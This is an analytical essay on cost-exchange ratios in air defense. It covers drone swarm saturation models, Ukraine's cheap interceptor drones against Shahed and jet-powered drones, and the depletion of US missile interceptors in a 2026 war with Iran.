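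Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for drones that defend a target against a swarm. Such drones could coordinate closely, hover in place and destroy several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling plausible in this case but "far from certain".

So far, attackers have used saturation more than defenders have. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* (2025) describes how Russia and Iran used massed drones to overwhelm advanced air defenses. This is weak evidence about which side will benefit in the long run, because the theory also predicts that attackers gain first. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues criticize most work on new weapons for assuming, without testing, that the weapons favor the attacker.

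### What filling the airspace would take

A simple calculation suggests that protecting one target need not take a prohibitive number of drones. Suppose a defender covers a dome with a radius r of 1 kilometer, and each drone can stop an attacker that passes within a distance c of 50 meters. The dome's area is 2πr² and each drone covers πc², so the defender needs at least 2(r/c)² = 800 drones. At $3,000 each, they cost $2.4 million. If batteries allow each drone to hover only a quarter of the time, the defender needs 3,200 drones, which cost $9.6 million. Doubling the radius quadruples the cost.

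But this gives each patch of the dome only one drone. An attacker can send ten drones through the same patch in quick succession, so the defender needs either ten drones there or a way to bring in others in time. A country also has many targets, and attackers can choose among them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that larger swarms could at first help attackers concentrate on poorly defended targets, or poorly defended parts of a target.

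The defending drones would also have to survive each interception. Most interceptor drones today are single-use, so each stops at most one attacker. In that respect they are more like interceptor missiles, for which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to keep favoring the attacker. Guns and other reusable ground weapons could matter more than defending swarms, which would make this part of the theory less relevant.

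Simulations of armed, reusable drones don't show saturation either. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 to 400 defenders against 50 to 100 attackers. The number of defenders needed grew in direct proportion to the number of attackers. With saturation, each additional attacker should have required fewer additional defenders. Larger swarms might behave differently.

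Equal numbers were not enough in their example of 40 identical drones on each side. The attackers steered around the defenders, then destroyed them and the target. Clark and colleagues summarize the attackers' strength as an effective number:

N_eff ≈ 5 × N_a × (λ_a / λ_d)^0.6 × e^(−1.8 × R_d / R_a)

One rule of thumb is that the defender needs about 2 × N_eff drones, where N_eff depends on the number of attackers and on both sides' rates of fire and weapon ranges. Against 50 attackers with equal weapons, that is about 83 defenders. If the defending drones fired twice as fast but had only two-thirds of the range, the defender would need about 99, so they are the better purchase only if each costs less than 83% as much as a drone with equal weapons. The rule may be optimistic, because the curve fitted to the underlying results still leaves about a fifth of the attackers alive when the defender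 has 2 × N_eff drones.

The range of the defenders' weapons matters even more below a threshold. When the weapons had only a short range, the effective size of the attacking swarm rose 10- to 100-fold, probably because attackers could steer around them. Many cheap short-range drones might therefore be a poor substitute for fewer longer-range ones.

Small differences in quality can also outweigh large differences in numbers. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* gave attackers a 10% longer weapon range, and in its more realistic simulations, 52 or 65 defenders were needed against 50 attackers. When the defenders had the longer range instead, only 37 or 30 were needed. These results, like those of Clark and colleagues, come from models, not tests with real drones.

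Good coordination seems achievable in simulation. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) compared two ways of assigning and steering defending drones against attackers that could dodge. Software that treated the attackers as rational opponents stopped the whole swarm 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for software that ignored their strategy. Both relied on perfect tracking, unlimited communication and defenders that were faster than the attackers. But two analysts who had interviewed at least a hundred experts wrote in War on the Rocks that they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere".

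### More than one round

Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has a single round, in which both sides use everything they have. It leaves out reinforcements, successive waves and repeated salvos. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern of scaling, but they have not explored this in depth.

Adding rounds could help the defender by letting it reinforce during the battle. In the invasion example with 10,000 soldiers on each side, 1,000 defenders face 10,000 attackers at one point. If 4,000 more defenders arrive before the battle ends, no attackers break through. A mobile defender could achieve with 10,000 soldiers what would take 50,000 spread along the front. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) similarly models a defender that reacts to the attacking drones as they move, while the attacker commits to its routes without knowing where the defending drones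 are. Reacting this way works only if the defender can track the attackers.

Repeated waves could also help the attacker. If the first wave uses up the interceptors around a target, the second meets gaps that a single-round model would not show. A defender with single-use drones would have to replace the used ones before the next wave, so its defense would depend on how many drones its factories could deliver each day as well as on its initial stock.

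The theory also assumes that the defender's investment grows with the attacker's. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect cybersecurity, and it applies equally to governments that put off buying interceptors. An attacker who automates against a defender who doesn't will gain at any scale.

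## Drones against drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's defense against Shahed attack drones is the best real-world example of mass production moving a cost-exchange ratio toward defense. In the first half of 2026, interceptor drones that cost much less than their targets helped Ukraine stop a growing share of attack drones, even as Russia launched more of them. That summer Russia switched to jet-powered drones that most of those interceptors can't catch, and Ukraine fell back partly on fighter aircraft and expensive missiles.

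### Output and prices

In July 2025 President Zelenskyy asked manufacturers for 1,000 interceptor drones a day (President of Ukraine, *President Meets with Interceptor Drone Manufacturers*, 2025). By December the military was receiving nearly 950 a day, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Nearly 950 anti-Shahed interceptor drones per day*). In early January the ministry put deliveries at more than 1,500 a day (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian troops now receive over 1,500 interceptor drones per day*, 2026).

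Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in late April that the military had already received twice as many interceptors in 2026 as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) put 2025 production at 100,000 interceptors. If the military received about that many that year, deliveries in early 2026 averaged roughly 1,700 a day.

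A typical interceptor, such as the Sting from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs about $2,300, according to Rushton's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 with Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000.

The Shahed's price is less certain, because nobody outside Russia sees the factory's accounts. CSIS chose $35,000 as the midpoint between the lowest estimate it found, $20,000, and the $50,000 that Forbes Ukraine uses. A British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone in 2022 estimated about $80,000. CSIS thinks the low estimates are realistic now that Russia builds the drones in bulk, so using $35,000 may make the cost-exchange ratio look better for the defense than it is.

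### What a kill costs

Ukrainian interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, in Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. That is about 4.2 sorties per kill, or a 24% success rate. Zelenskyy puts the rate at 68%, and the security council puts it at over 60%. The figures probably differ because Syrskyi's sorties include interceptors that were launched too late or into bad weather and never found a target. The cost of a kill should include those launches, unless the interceptor returned and could fly again.

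The table gives the cost-exchange ratio for three Shahed prices.

| Basis | Interceptor price | Interceptor cost per kill | Shahed at $20,000 | Shahed at $35,000 | Shahed at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One launch, always hits | $2,300 | $2,300 | 8.7 | 15 | 22 |
| One launch, always hits | $5,000 | $5,000 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 68% success | $2,300 | $3,400 | 5.9 | 10 | 15 |
| 68% success | $5,000 | $7,400 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
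| 4.2 sorties per kill | $2,300 | $9,700 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 4.2 sorties per kill | $5,000 | $21,000 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The $9,700 in the fifth row is close to Zelenskyy's figure of about $10,000 per Shahed, which suggests that his figure also counts failed launches.

The $9,700 per kill covers interceptors but not crews and radars. At $35,000 per Shahed, Ukraine could spend another $25,000 per kill and still break even, or about $38 million a month for 1,500 kills. If 5,000 people work on interception at $2,500 a month each, and $200 million of radars and ground stations wear out over two years, they add about $21 million a month, or $13,900 per kill. The ratio of the Shahed's cost to Ukraine's cost per kill then falls from 3.6 to 1.5. If the same crews and radars made 3,000 kills a month, the ratio would be 2.1. As long as crews have time to spare, shooting down one more drone costs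 Ukraine only interceptors, so the marginal ratio is better than either average.

Decoys, by contrast, make the exchange less favorable to the defender. The 1,500 drones destroyed were of "various types", and decoys make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. If a third of the targets were decoys that cost nothing, the average target would be worth $23,000, and the ratio with crews and radars included would be almost exactly 1.

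Production probably didn't limit the defense in February. At 1,500 a day, the military would have received about 42,000 interceptors that month, nearly seven for every sortie it flew. Some of these went into stocks and training, and sorties rose by nearly 55% in March, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). But an interceptor is useful only to a trained crew that is near the drone's path and gets a warning in time, and more factories don't provide those conditions.

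### Which drones to count

Some published kill totals mix Shaheds with the small drones that both armies fly over the front. These small drones cost $300 to $400 each, and Ukraine made about 3 million of them in 2025, according to Just Security (2026). Shooting one down with a $2,300 interceptor gives a ratio of target cost to interceptor cost of at most 0.17. Multiplying a mixed total by the price of a Shahed would therefore overstate the value of the drones destroyed.

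Counts of Russian drones downed in February 2026 differ by a factor of nine, even without the interceptors' own total. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defenses down over 30,000 aerial targets in February* lists 3,238 Shahed-type drones, 682 reconnaissance drones and 26,008 others. NV's *Record-breaking 15,438 Russian UAVs downed as Ukraine's air defense efficiency surges* (2026) reports Fedorov's verified total of 15,438 for the front line and the cities together.

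| Drones destroyed in February 2026 | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| By interceptor drones, all types | over 1,500 | Syrskyi |
| Shahed-type only | 3,238 | Air defense forces |
| Front line and cities, verified | 15,438 | Fedorov |
| All uncrewed aircraft | about 29,900 | Air defense forces |

*Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports, citing the Air Force, that interceptor drones make about 30% of kills nationwide. In the first row, 1,500 is just 5% of 29,900, so the figures fit only if the Air Force leaves out most front-line drones. Syrskyi said interceptors brought down over 70% of Shaheds around Kyiv.

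Ukraine reported destroying a record of more than 33,000 drones with "interceptor systems" in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026). If interceptor sorties rose 55% from February, there would have been about 9,800 in March, so other weapons or front-line crews outside that count must have destroyed most of the 33,000.

### Larger salvos

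Ukraine stopped 80% of Russia's long-range drones in October 2025, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* (2025). By May 2026 it was stopping 91.5%. Marcus Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* reports 7,503 launches that month, roughly 40% more than in October, yet the number of drones that got through fell from 1,077 to 634 and the number of places hit from 979 to 458. Welsch relies largely on Ukrainian Air Force reports, so this is not an independent measurement, though the damage reports are consistent with it. He credits better coordination as well as the new interceptors, and nobody has separated their effects.

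If interceptor drones had made all 6,900 of May's kills at $9,700 each, they would have cost about $67 million, the price of 16 Patriot interceptors.

Russia first responded with larger attacks, launching 948 drones within 24 hours on April 24 and 892 in the wave of May 13, but these did not overwhelm the defense. In the major strikes of June 15, July 2 and July 6, Ukraine stopped 93% to 96% of the drones, more than its monthly average (Welsch 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*). These results are only weak evidence against the salvo models, which describe saturation by drones that arrive within a few minutes of each other. The 948 drones averaged only about 40 an hour, and the biggest waves mostly go to Kyiv, where the defenses are densest. Pilots have a harder time over the Black Sea, where up to 50 drones can arrive within 30 seconds and there are no landmarks to steer by.

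Russia changed its routes and altitudes too. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones* (2026) reported that some Shaheds flew extremely low. Others flew as high as 3 miles. In June, Russia sent fewer drones at the cities, and the Ukrainian Air Force suspected that Russia was using more of them near the front, where crews have less time to intercept them. If so, the interceptors had made long-range propeller-drone attacks a worse use of Russia's money.

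### Jet-powered drones

Harasym and colleagues counted around 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. In *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (Adamowski, 2026), a manager at the Ukrainian drone maker Grim Tech said Russia was attacking Kyiv almost entirely with jets because interceptors had been stopping about 90% of the older drones.

Jet Shaheds cruise at about 280 to 310 miles per hour and can reach 400 when closing on a target, according to the Ukrainian legislator Serhiy Rakhmanin in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). The Geran-4, the most common jet model in July, flies much higher than the propeller version. It uses cameras to pick out targets and can keep tracking one after losing contact with its operator, according to Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*.

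A faster drone is harder to catch and leaves defenders less time to react. Suppose a radar spots a drone 12 miles away, and a crew needs 90 seconds to launch an interceptor that flies at 180 miles per hour. A drone flying at 150 miles per hour covers the 12 miles in 4.8 minutes, which gives the interceptor 3.3 minutes in the air, enough to reach a flight path almost 10 miles to the side. If the drone flies at 300 miles per hour, the interceptor gets 0.9 minutes and can reach only 2.7 miles. Ukraine would need almost four times as many crews to cover the same line, even if interceptors cost nothing.

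In this example, a 280-mile-per-hour interceptor would extend the reach from 2.7 miles to 4.2. Spotting the drone at 20 miles instead of 12 would extend it to 7.5 miles, so better radar may help more than a faster interceptor. But a slow interceptor gets only one pass, because it can't turn and chase a jet it has missed.

The overall interception rate fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July. Ukraine intercepted a much smaller share of the jet Shaheds. By Zelenskyy's figures, Russia launched 2,730 of them in September and Ukraine stopped 1,500, or 55%. The rate for jets was 66% in October, against 89% for ordinary Shaheds (Armed Forces of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, 2026), and 77% in the last week of November (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026). The table converts these figures to weekly numbers,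 with October and November launches estimated from the published rates.

| Period | Jets launched per week | Share stopped | Jets that got through per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 640 | 55% | 290 |
| October 2026 | about 880 | 66% | about 300 |
| Late November 2026 | about 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

The defense improved quickly enough to hold the number of leakers roughly steady while launches rose by about 70%. Still, with the 70 or so other drones that also got through that week, leakers were running at about 1,400 a month, more than twice the May figure. (The two counts come from different compilers and may not match exactly.)

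### What the reply costs

On December 6, Commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said that Ukraine was stopping at least 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones. He credited F-16 fighters with 40% of those kills and said that air-to-air missiles were in short supply, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). He also said that Ukraine was intercepting 95% to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, which is higher than the 91% his General Staff reported a week earlier for all drones other than jets.

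A jet Shahed costs an estimated $50,000 or so. The estimate is based on adding a cheap turbojet, which Rakhmanin says costs $15,000 to $20,000, to a $35,000 Shahed and allowing for the piston engine it replaces. Russia may pay more or less. Rakhmanin says it gets cheap Chinese engines that Ukraine can't buy, while Welsch describes the Chinese imports as costly and a bottleneck.

CSIS prices an AIM-9X, a missile that fighters and some ground launchers fire, at slightly over $1 million. Used against a $50,000 drone, it gives a cost-exchange ratio of 0.05. If Ukraine uses such a missile for one in 20 of the jet drones it destroys, that missile alone costs as much as all 20 drones. Fighters can use cheaper weapons, and Drapatyi did not say what they fired. But Ukraine relies on F-16s for 40% of its kills and is running short of air-to-air missiles, so it almost certainly uses such missiles for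 more than one kill in 20. On these figures, the ratio against jet drones was below 1 in the autumn of 2026.

A cheap, fast interceptor would fix this, and Ukrainian companies are racing to build one. General Cherry was developing a version of its Bullet interceptor with a booster and a top speed of about 280 miles per hour. Grim Tech aimed for 310 to 435 miles per hour with its jet interceptor, which it hoped to show by the end of October. Zelenskyy announced in September that Ukraine had tested four new designs, though none was ready for mass production.

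The cost-exchange ratio again depends on the price of the engine. Rakhmanin says certified turbojets good enough for this job cost $45,000 to $100,000. The table leaves out the cost of the rest of the interceptor, including its guidance system, which he also calls expensive, so the ratios are upper limits. The table also assumes each interceptor flies once.

| Engine price | Ratio at 60% success | Ratio at 4.2 sorties per kill |
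|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| $20,000 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| $45,000 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| $100,000 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

BlueBird Tech, another Ukrainian company, has made it a design requirement that its interceptor cost less than its target. This isn't quite enough to break even, because at a 60% success rate the interceptor can cost at most 60% of the target's price, or $30,000 against a $50,000 drone.

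Zelenskyy says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. If all of it went on jet drones, offsetting them would cost Ukraine $6 billion at a cost-exchange ratio of 2 and $24 billion at a ratio of 0.5.

### Guns, jamming and lasers

Guns, jammers and lasers don't use up an expensive weapon with each kill, so most of their cost is in equipment and crews. A $10 million laser would cost $50,000 per kill if it destroyed 200 drones before wearing out, and $5,000 per kill if it destroyed 2,000. The attacker can limit the number of kills by flying drones around or above the laser.

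Guns have the longest record against drones. Ukraine's mobile fire groups use machine guns, shoulder-fired missiles and jammers, and UNITED24 Media calls the radar-guided Gepard gun highly effective against Shaheds. But neither the fire groups nor the Gepard can reach a drone flying 3 miles up. In May 2026 Ukraine told regional authorities to help pay for automated gun turrets, which would reduce the need for crews but not reach any higher.

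Jamming is cheaper still, since one transmitter can mislead many drones by feeding them false satellite positions. For a time Ukraine relied on it more and more because there were too many Shaheds to shoot down, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Russia has responded with antennas that filter out jamming signals and mobile-phone links that let operators correct a drone's course in flight. A Geran-4 that steers by camera at the end of its flight doesn't need a satellite signal for that stage, so jamming should become less useful as jet drones replace older models.

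CSIS also urged Ukraine's partners to test high-energy lasers there, such as the 50-kilowatt weapon that the American company RTX mounts on an armored vehicle. Lasers are among the hardest weapons for an attacker to exhaust. But the Ukrainian military's list of what brought down October's drones doesn't include them. It credits aircraft, missiles, mobile fire groups, drone operators and electronic warfare.

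The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air-power research group, recommends combining several kinds of weapon and backing them with passive measures such as netting, dispersal and hardened shelters. Passive measures don't have to catch up with a drone, so faster drones don't make them obsolete, although a jet-powered drone hits a net harder. They reduce the damage done by each drone that gets through, but don't change the cost of intercepting one.

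### Do drones favor the attacker?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues warned against assuming that new weapons help the attacker. Their *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022) argues that enthusiasts had overlooked how vulnerable drones are. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), also theirs, adds that drones need costly equipment and trained operators, and that a defender can defeat them by hiding its forces.

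The first half of 2026 supports them. The side that had adapted most recently had the advantage. Russia sent more drones than ever, but fewer got through because Ukraine had built sensors, trained crews and bought interceptors.

Their argument fits the Shahed less well in other ways. The first of those 2022 articles is mainly about large surveillance and strike drones that are meant to return, so losing most of them would be ruinous, whereas Russia can lose 90% of its Shaheds and keep attacking. Soldiers and vehicles can move and hide, but a power station can't. The defender now needs equipment and trained operators too, since a Shahed can follow a preset route while most interceptors need a pilot.

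### How long the ratio moved, and what AI contributed

The cost-exchange ratio against propeller-driven Shaheds shifted toward defense and has stayed there. It was probably around 3 to 4 counting only interceptors, and closer to 1 or 2 including crews, radars and decoys, compared with about 0.01 for a Patriot. For the drone campaign as a whole, the improvement lasted about half a year, from the winter of 2025–26 until jet-powered drones arrived in July.

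The jets were no surprise, since *Drone Saturation*, which covers launches up to March 2025, had already described a jet-powered Geran flying at 340 to 370 miles per hour. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to prepare. With a year's notice, Ukraine might have had faster interceptors in production by July. Ukraine's success also forced Russia to buy a more expensive drone, which is a lasting gain, though Russia seems able to afford it.

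AI and automated factories played little part in these developments. Ukraine expanded output through more than 20 companies, standard designs and faster purchasing. Russia used Chinese parts and cheap labor, including African workers, according to CSIS, and teenagers, according to Rushton. A Ukrainian system meant to let a few operators control many interceptors was still in development at the start of 2026. In October, manufacturers were still training AI to help interceptors pursue their targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. Russia's Geran-4 already had autonomous guidance for the end of its flight, so software may have helped the attacker more than the defender in 2026.

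AI guidance could still help Ukraine by raising the success rate and reducing the number of pilots needed. Going from 4.2 sorties per kill to 2 would save about $5,000 per kill on interceptors at $2,300 each, or about $99,000 per kill on engines at $45,000 each. Automated production would matter most for the engines. Rakhmanin says Russia has at least two plants making turbojets, while Ukraine can build them only in small numbers.

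## Missile interceptors in the 2026 Iran war

In Ukraine, factories delivered interceptor drones faster than crews could use them. The United States and its partners had the opposite problem in the 2026 war with Iran. They shot down most of the ballistic missiles that threatened them but used up interceptors that will take years to replace.

### Who fired at whom

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, killing its supreme leader and destroying much of its navy and air force. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases. A ceasefire stopped most of the fighting after 39 days, but combat had resumed by July. On December 6, talks were stalled and the Houthis were attacking the Saudi capital, according to *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026).

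Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told Congress in May that the United States and its partners had shot down more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and over 6,000 one-way attack drones (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*, 2026). Iran reportedly fired 2,308 ballistic missiles in the first 120 days, sending 31% of its missiles toward Israel and the rest toward the Gulf (Popular Information, *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition*).

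Some of those missiles failed at launch, and others were heading for places that didn't need defending. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* estimates that the defenders fired at 1,691 missiles. Dividing Cooper's 1,500 by that number gives a success rate of around 90%, although the two figures come from different counts. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the success rates as high but not perfect. Some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they did not seriously hamper American operations.

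The United States fired more interceptors than Israel did to defend Israel from ballistic missiles. It fired over 200 THAAD interceptors and more than 100 naval ones, while Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrow interceptors and about 90 shorter-range David's Sling interceptors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026). The two countries had agreed on this division beforehand. Israel saved its best interceptors and used cheaper systems against Hezbollah and the Houthis. The Pentagon's spokesman said both countries had shared the burden equitably.

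### What the defenders fired

The Pentagon doesn't publish its interceptor stocks, so outside estimates rely on budget documents and leaks. The table gives CSIS's estimates for the first 39 days of the war. The prewar stocks come from the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors* (2026), the Patriot figures from Small Wars Journal, and the other use and price figures from Fox News. SM-3 and SM-6 are ship-launched Standard Missiles. The last column assumes that each interceptor stops one missile and that the missile costs $1 million, the figure in Pimpale's example.

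| Interceptor | Stock before the war | Fired by the ceasefire | Price each | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3) | 2,330 | 1,060 to 1,430 | $3.9 million | 0.26 |
| THAAD | 360 | 190 to 290 | $15.5 million | 0.06 |
| SM-3 | 410 | 130 to 250 | $28.7 million | 0.03 |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | 190 to 370 | $5.3 million | 0.19 |

Later counts differ from these and from each other. In August, American officials put the total at about 1,700 Patriot, 200 THAAD and 150 Standard interceptors, according to a news article that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Standard figure is less than half of CSIS's lowest estimate. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* had already noted reports that the true number was near the bottom of its range.

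Estimates of the US THAAD stock differ even on its prewar size. CSIS raised its prewar figure from 360 to 452 and estimated that 234 to 278 remained in July (Stars and Stripes, 2026). But CNN's sources said in August that nearly 80% were gone (Aris, 2026, *US has burned through half Patriot, 80% of THAAD interceptors fighting Iran*). For Patriot, the same sources said half were gone, while CSIS estimated about 65%, leaving 759 to 827. Officials' count of 1,700 would be 73% of the prewar stock. Some of this gap may come from up to 400 older Patriot missiles that CSIS leaves out of its stock.

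### Drones and ballistic missiles

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that replacing the interceptors used through August 1 would cost $13.1 billion. Dividing that by the 7,500 drones and missiles that Cooper counted gives about $1.7 million per weapon, which is misleading because few of those interceptors were fired at drones. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* found that American forces rarely used Patriot and SM-6 against drones, although the Gulf states may have done so in the first days.

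The cost per ballistic missile stopped depends on how many of the 1,500 the United States shot down. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* assumes that the United States shot down 40% to 60% of all incoming weapons. At that rate, it would have stopped 600 to 900 ballistic missiles at $15 million to $22 million each, or somewhat less if missiles stopped after the ceasefire are included. The 2,050 interceptors in the August count work out to 2.3 to 3.4 per missile stopped. Popular Information assumes only 1.7 per missile, which would mean that the United States engaged about 1,200 missiles at $11 million each.

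Outsiders can only guess at what Iran pays for a missile. At $1 million per missile, the cost-exchange ratio is between 0.05 and 0.09, and at $3 million it is between 0.14 and 0.27. Defense would break even only if each Iranian missile cost at least $11 million.

In April, General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said American forces had intercepted just over 1,700 drones and missiles combined, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. That is less than a quarter of Cooper's total for the whole coalition. The figures can be consistent if American forces intercepted a larger share of the missiles than of the drones. If they intercepted less than a quarter of the missiles too, each missile interception cost them over $35 million.

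Drones were cheaper to stop, but the ratio could still be poor. The United States and the Gulf states didn't have enough cheap interceptors, so they used helicopters and planes with guns, and air-to-air missiles such as the AIM-120, which costs about $1 million. Against a $35,000 Shahed, an AIM-120 gives a ratio of 0.03. At that price, the 6,000 drones would have cost Iran about $210 million, so the defenders would have spent more than Iran if they fired more than about 210 AIM-120s, or one for every 29 drones. Guns may have done better. If a patrol costs $100,000 to fly, the ratio is 1.4 if it shoots down four drones and 0.35 if it shoots down only one.

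Cheap interceptor drones could have changed this. At Ukraine's February rate of 4.2 sorties per kill and $2,300 per interceptor, shooting down 6,000 drones would have taken about 25,000 interceptors and cost $58 million. Ukraine was receiving that many interceptors every 17 days. The Gulf states would also have needed trained crews in the right places from the start, because over 2,000 of the attacking drones came in the first four days.

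### June 2025 and the Red Sea

The June 2025 war had already shown how quickly fighting could use up interceptors. Iran launched 588 ballistic missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar over 12 days, according to Popular Information. The United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, according to *Last Rounds?*. At the prices in the table, those would cost $4.6 billion, or $14 million for each of the 322 missiles that the defenders tried to shoot down, not counting Israel's interceptors. JINSA, which counted 574 Iranian missiles, estimated that THAAD and Arrow together downed 201 and that 57 hit populated areas. In the Red Sea, American ships fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 interceptors at Houthi weapons, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. The Houthis fired fewer weapons at a time over a much longer period, so the navy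 had time to reload, and the campaign is weaker evidence of what a large salvo costs the defender.

### Time, not money

Replacing the interceptors would cost $13.1 billion, less than 1% of the $1.5 trillion defense budget President Trump requested for 2027. A country with Iran's budget could not afford a cost-exchange ratio of 0.05, but the United States can when fighting Iran. CSIS concludes that time, rather than money, is the problem today.

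Factories make about 650 PAC-3s a year, and about half go to other countries. At that rate, the United States would need more than five years to replace 1,700. It received only 172 Patriot interceptors in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war. Firing two interceptors at each would take more than 1,000 interceptors, or about a year and a half of global PAC-3 production.

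New orders won't refill stocks soon. CSIS estimates that a full year's order takes about 52 months to arrive from the start of the budget process, including the time Congress needs, the wait for the first missile and the production of the rest. PAC-3s in the Army's 2027 request should start arriving in May 2029, and CSIS expects stocks to return to prewar levels that year. CBO thinks restocking certain interceptors will probably take at least five years, even at a higher production rate. CSIS's Mark Cancian says in Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* that the White House could shorten the wait by making allies wait longer. The shortage is mostly a result of small past orders, with American purchases of PAC-3s averaging only 225 a year over the past decade.

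Army chief of staff General Randy George warned in December 2025 that the Army was critically short of missile-defense munitions and that the shortage would last into 2030, according to *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (CBS News, 2026). In November 2026, Congress's watchdog agency found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan connecting munitions production and funding to what the military needs (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

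Officials disagree about how serious the munitions shortfall is. Trump said in September that the country had more munitions than it could conceivably use. That month the Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). CSIS thinks that the United States has enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war and that the danger is a shortage in the next war, especially one against China.

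The shortage has already moved risk to Europe, including Ukraine, where PAC-3s fired over the Gulf might have stopped Russian missiles. The United States sent Patriots from Europe to the Middle East, and an American defense official told the Associated Press that stocks in Europe were "beyond critical". NATO's military spokesman denied this, saying that the alliance had enough to defend itself and supply Ukraine (Gulf News' *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026)).

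### Attacking the launchers

Destroying a launcher stops every missile it would have fired later, so the United States and Israel attacked launchers, factories and depots while intercepting missiles. In the 1964 damage-limiting study, destroying missiles before launch also appeared more cost-effective than interceptors.

A week into the war, Iran was firing 83% fewer drones and 90% fewer ballistic missiles, according to *Last Rounds?*. The 90% drop must be measured from the peak, not from the average of 125 missiles a day over the first four days. Even if Iran had kept up that average for a full week before cutting it by 90%, it would have launched only about 1,260 missiles in total by the ceasefire, fewer than the 1,500 that Cooper says the defenders shot down.

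CBO estimates that replacing munitions other than interceptors will cost $8.5 billion, including $7.3 billion for land-attack cruise missiles. At $11 million to $22 million per interception, the strikes would save that much if they prevented the launch of 390 to 770 missiles that defenders would otherwise have had to stop. That is three to six days of launches at the opening rate. At that rate, Iran would have fired 4,750 missiles by the ceasefire, but it fired around 2,300 in 120 days. The strikes therefore paid for themselves if they caused about a third of the difference.

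This leaves out the cost of fuel, crews and aircraft, some of which the United States lost, including four F-15 fighters. The whole operation cost $33.4 billion through June, including $22.3 billion for munitions. Adding all of the other $11.1 billion to the cost of the strikes would raise the number they had to prevent to between 890 and 1,800. However, many of the 13,629 strike munitions hit ships, air bases and other targets unrelated to missiles.

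It is unclear how much of the drop the strikes caused, because Iran may have held missiles back for a longer war. American intelligence estimated in May that Iran still had about 70% of its prewar missiles. The missing 30% includes missiles Iran fired, so the strikes on depots probably destroyed only a small part of the stock. Strikes on launchers seem to have delayed launches more than they prevented them, and Iran was firing again in July, though more slowly than before the ceasefire.

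The comparison also applies only once a war has begun. Iran launched these missiles because the United States and Israel had attacked it, so the strikes were not a saving compared with peace.

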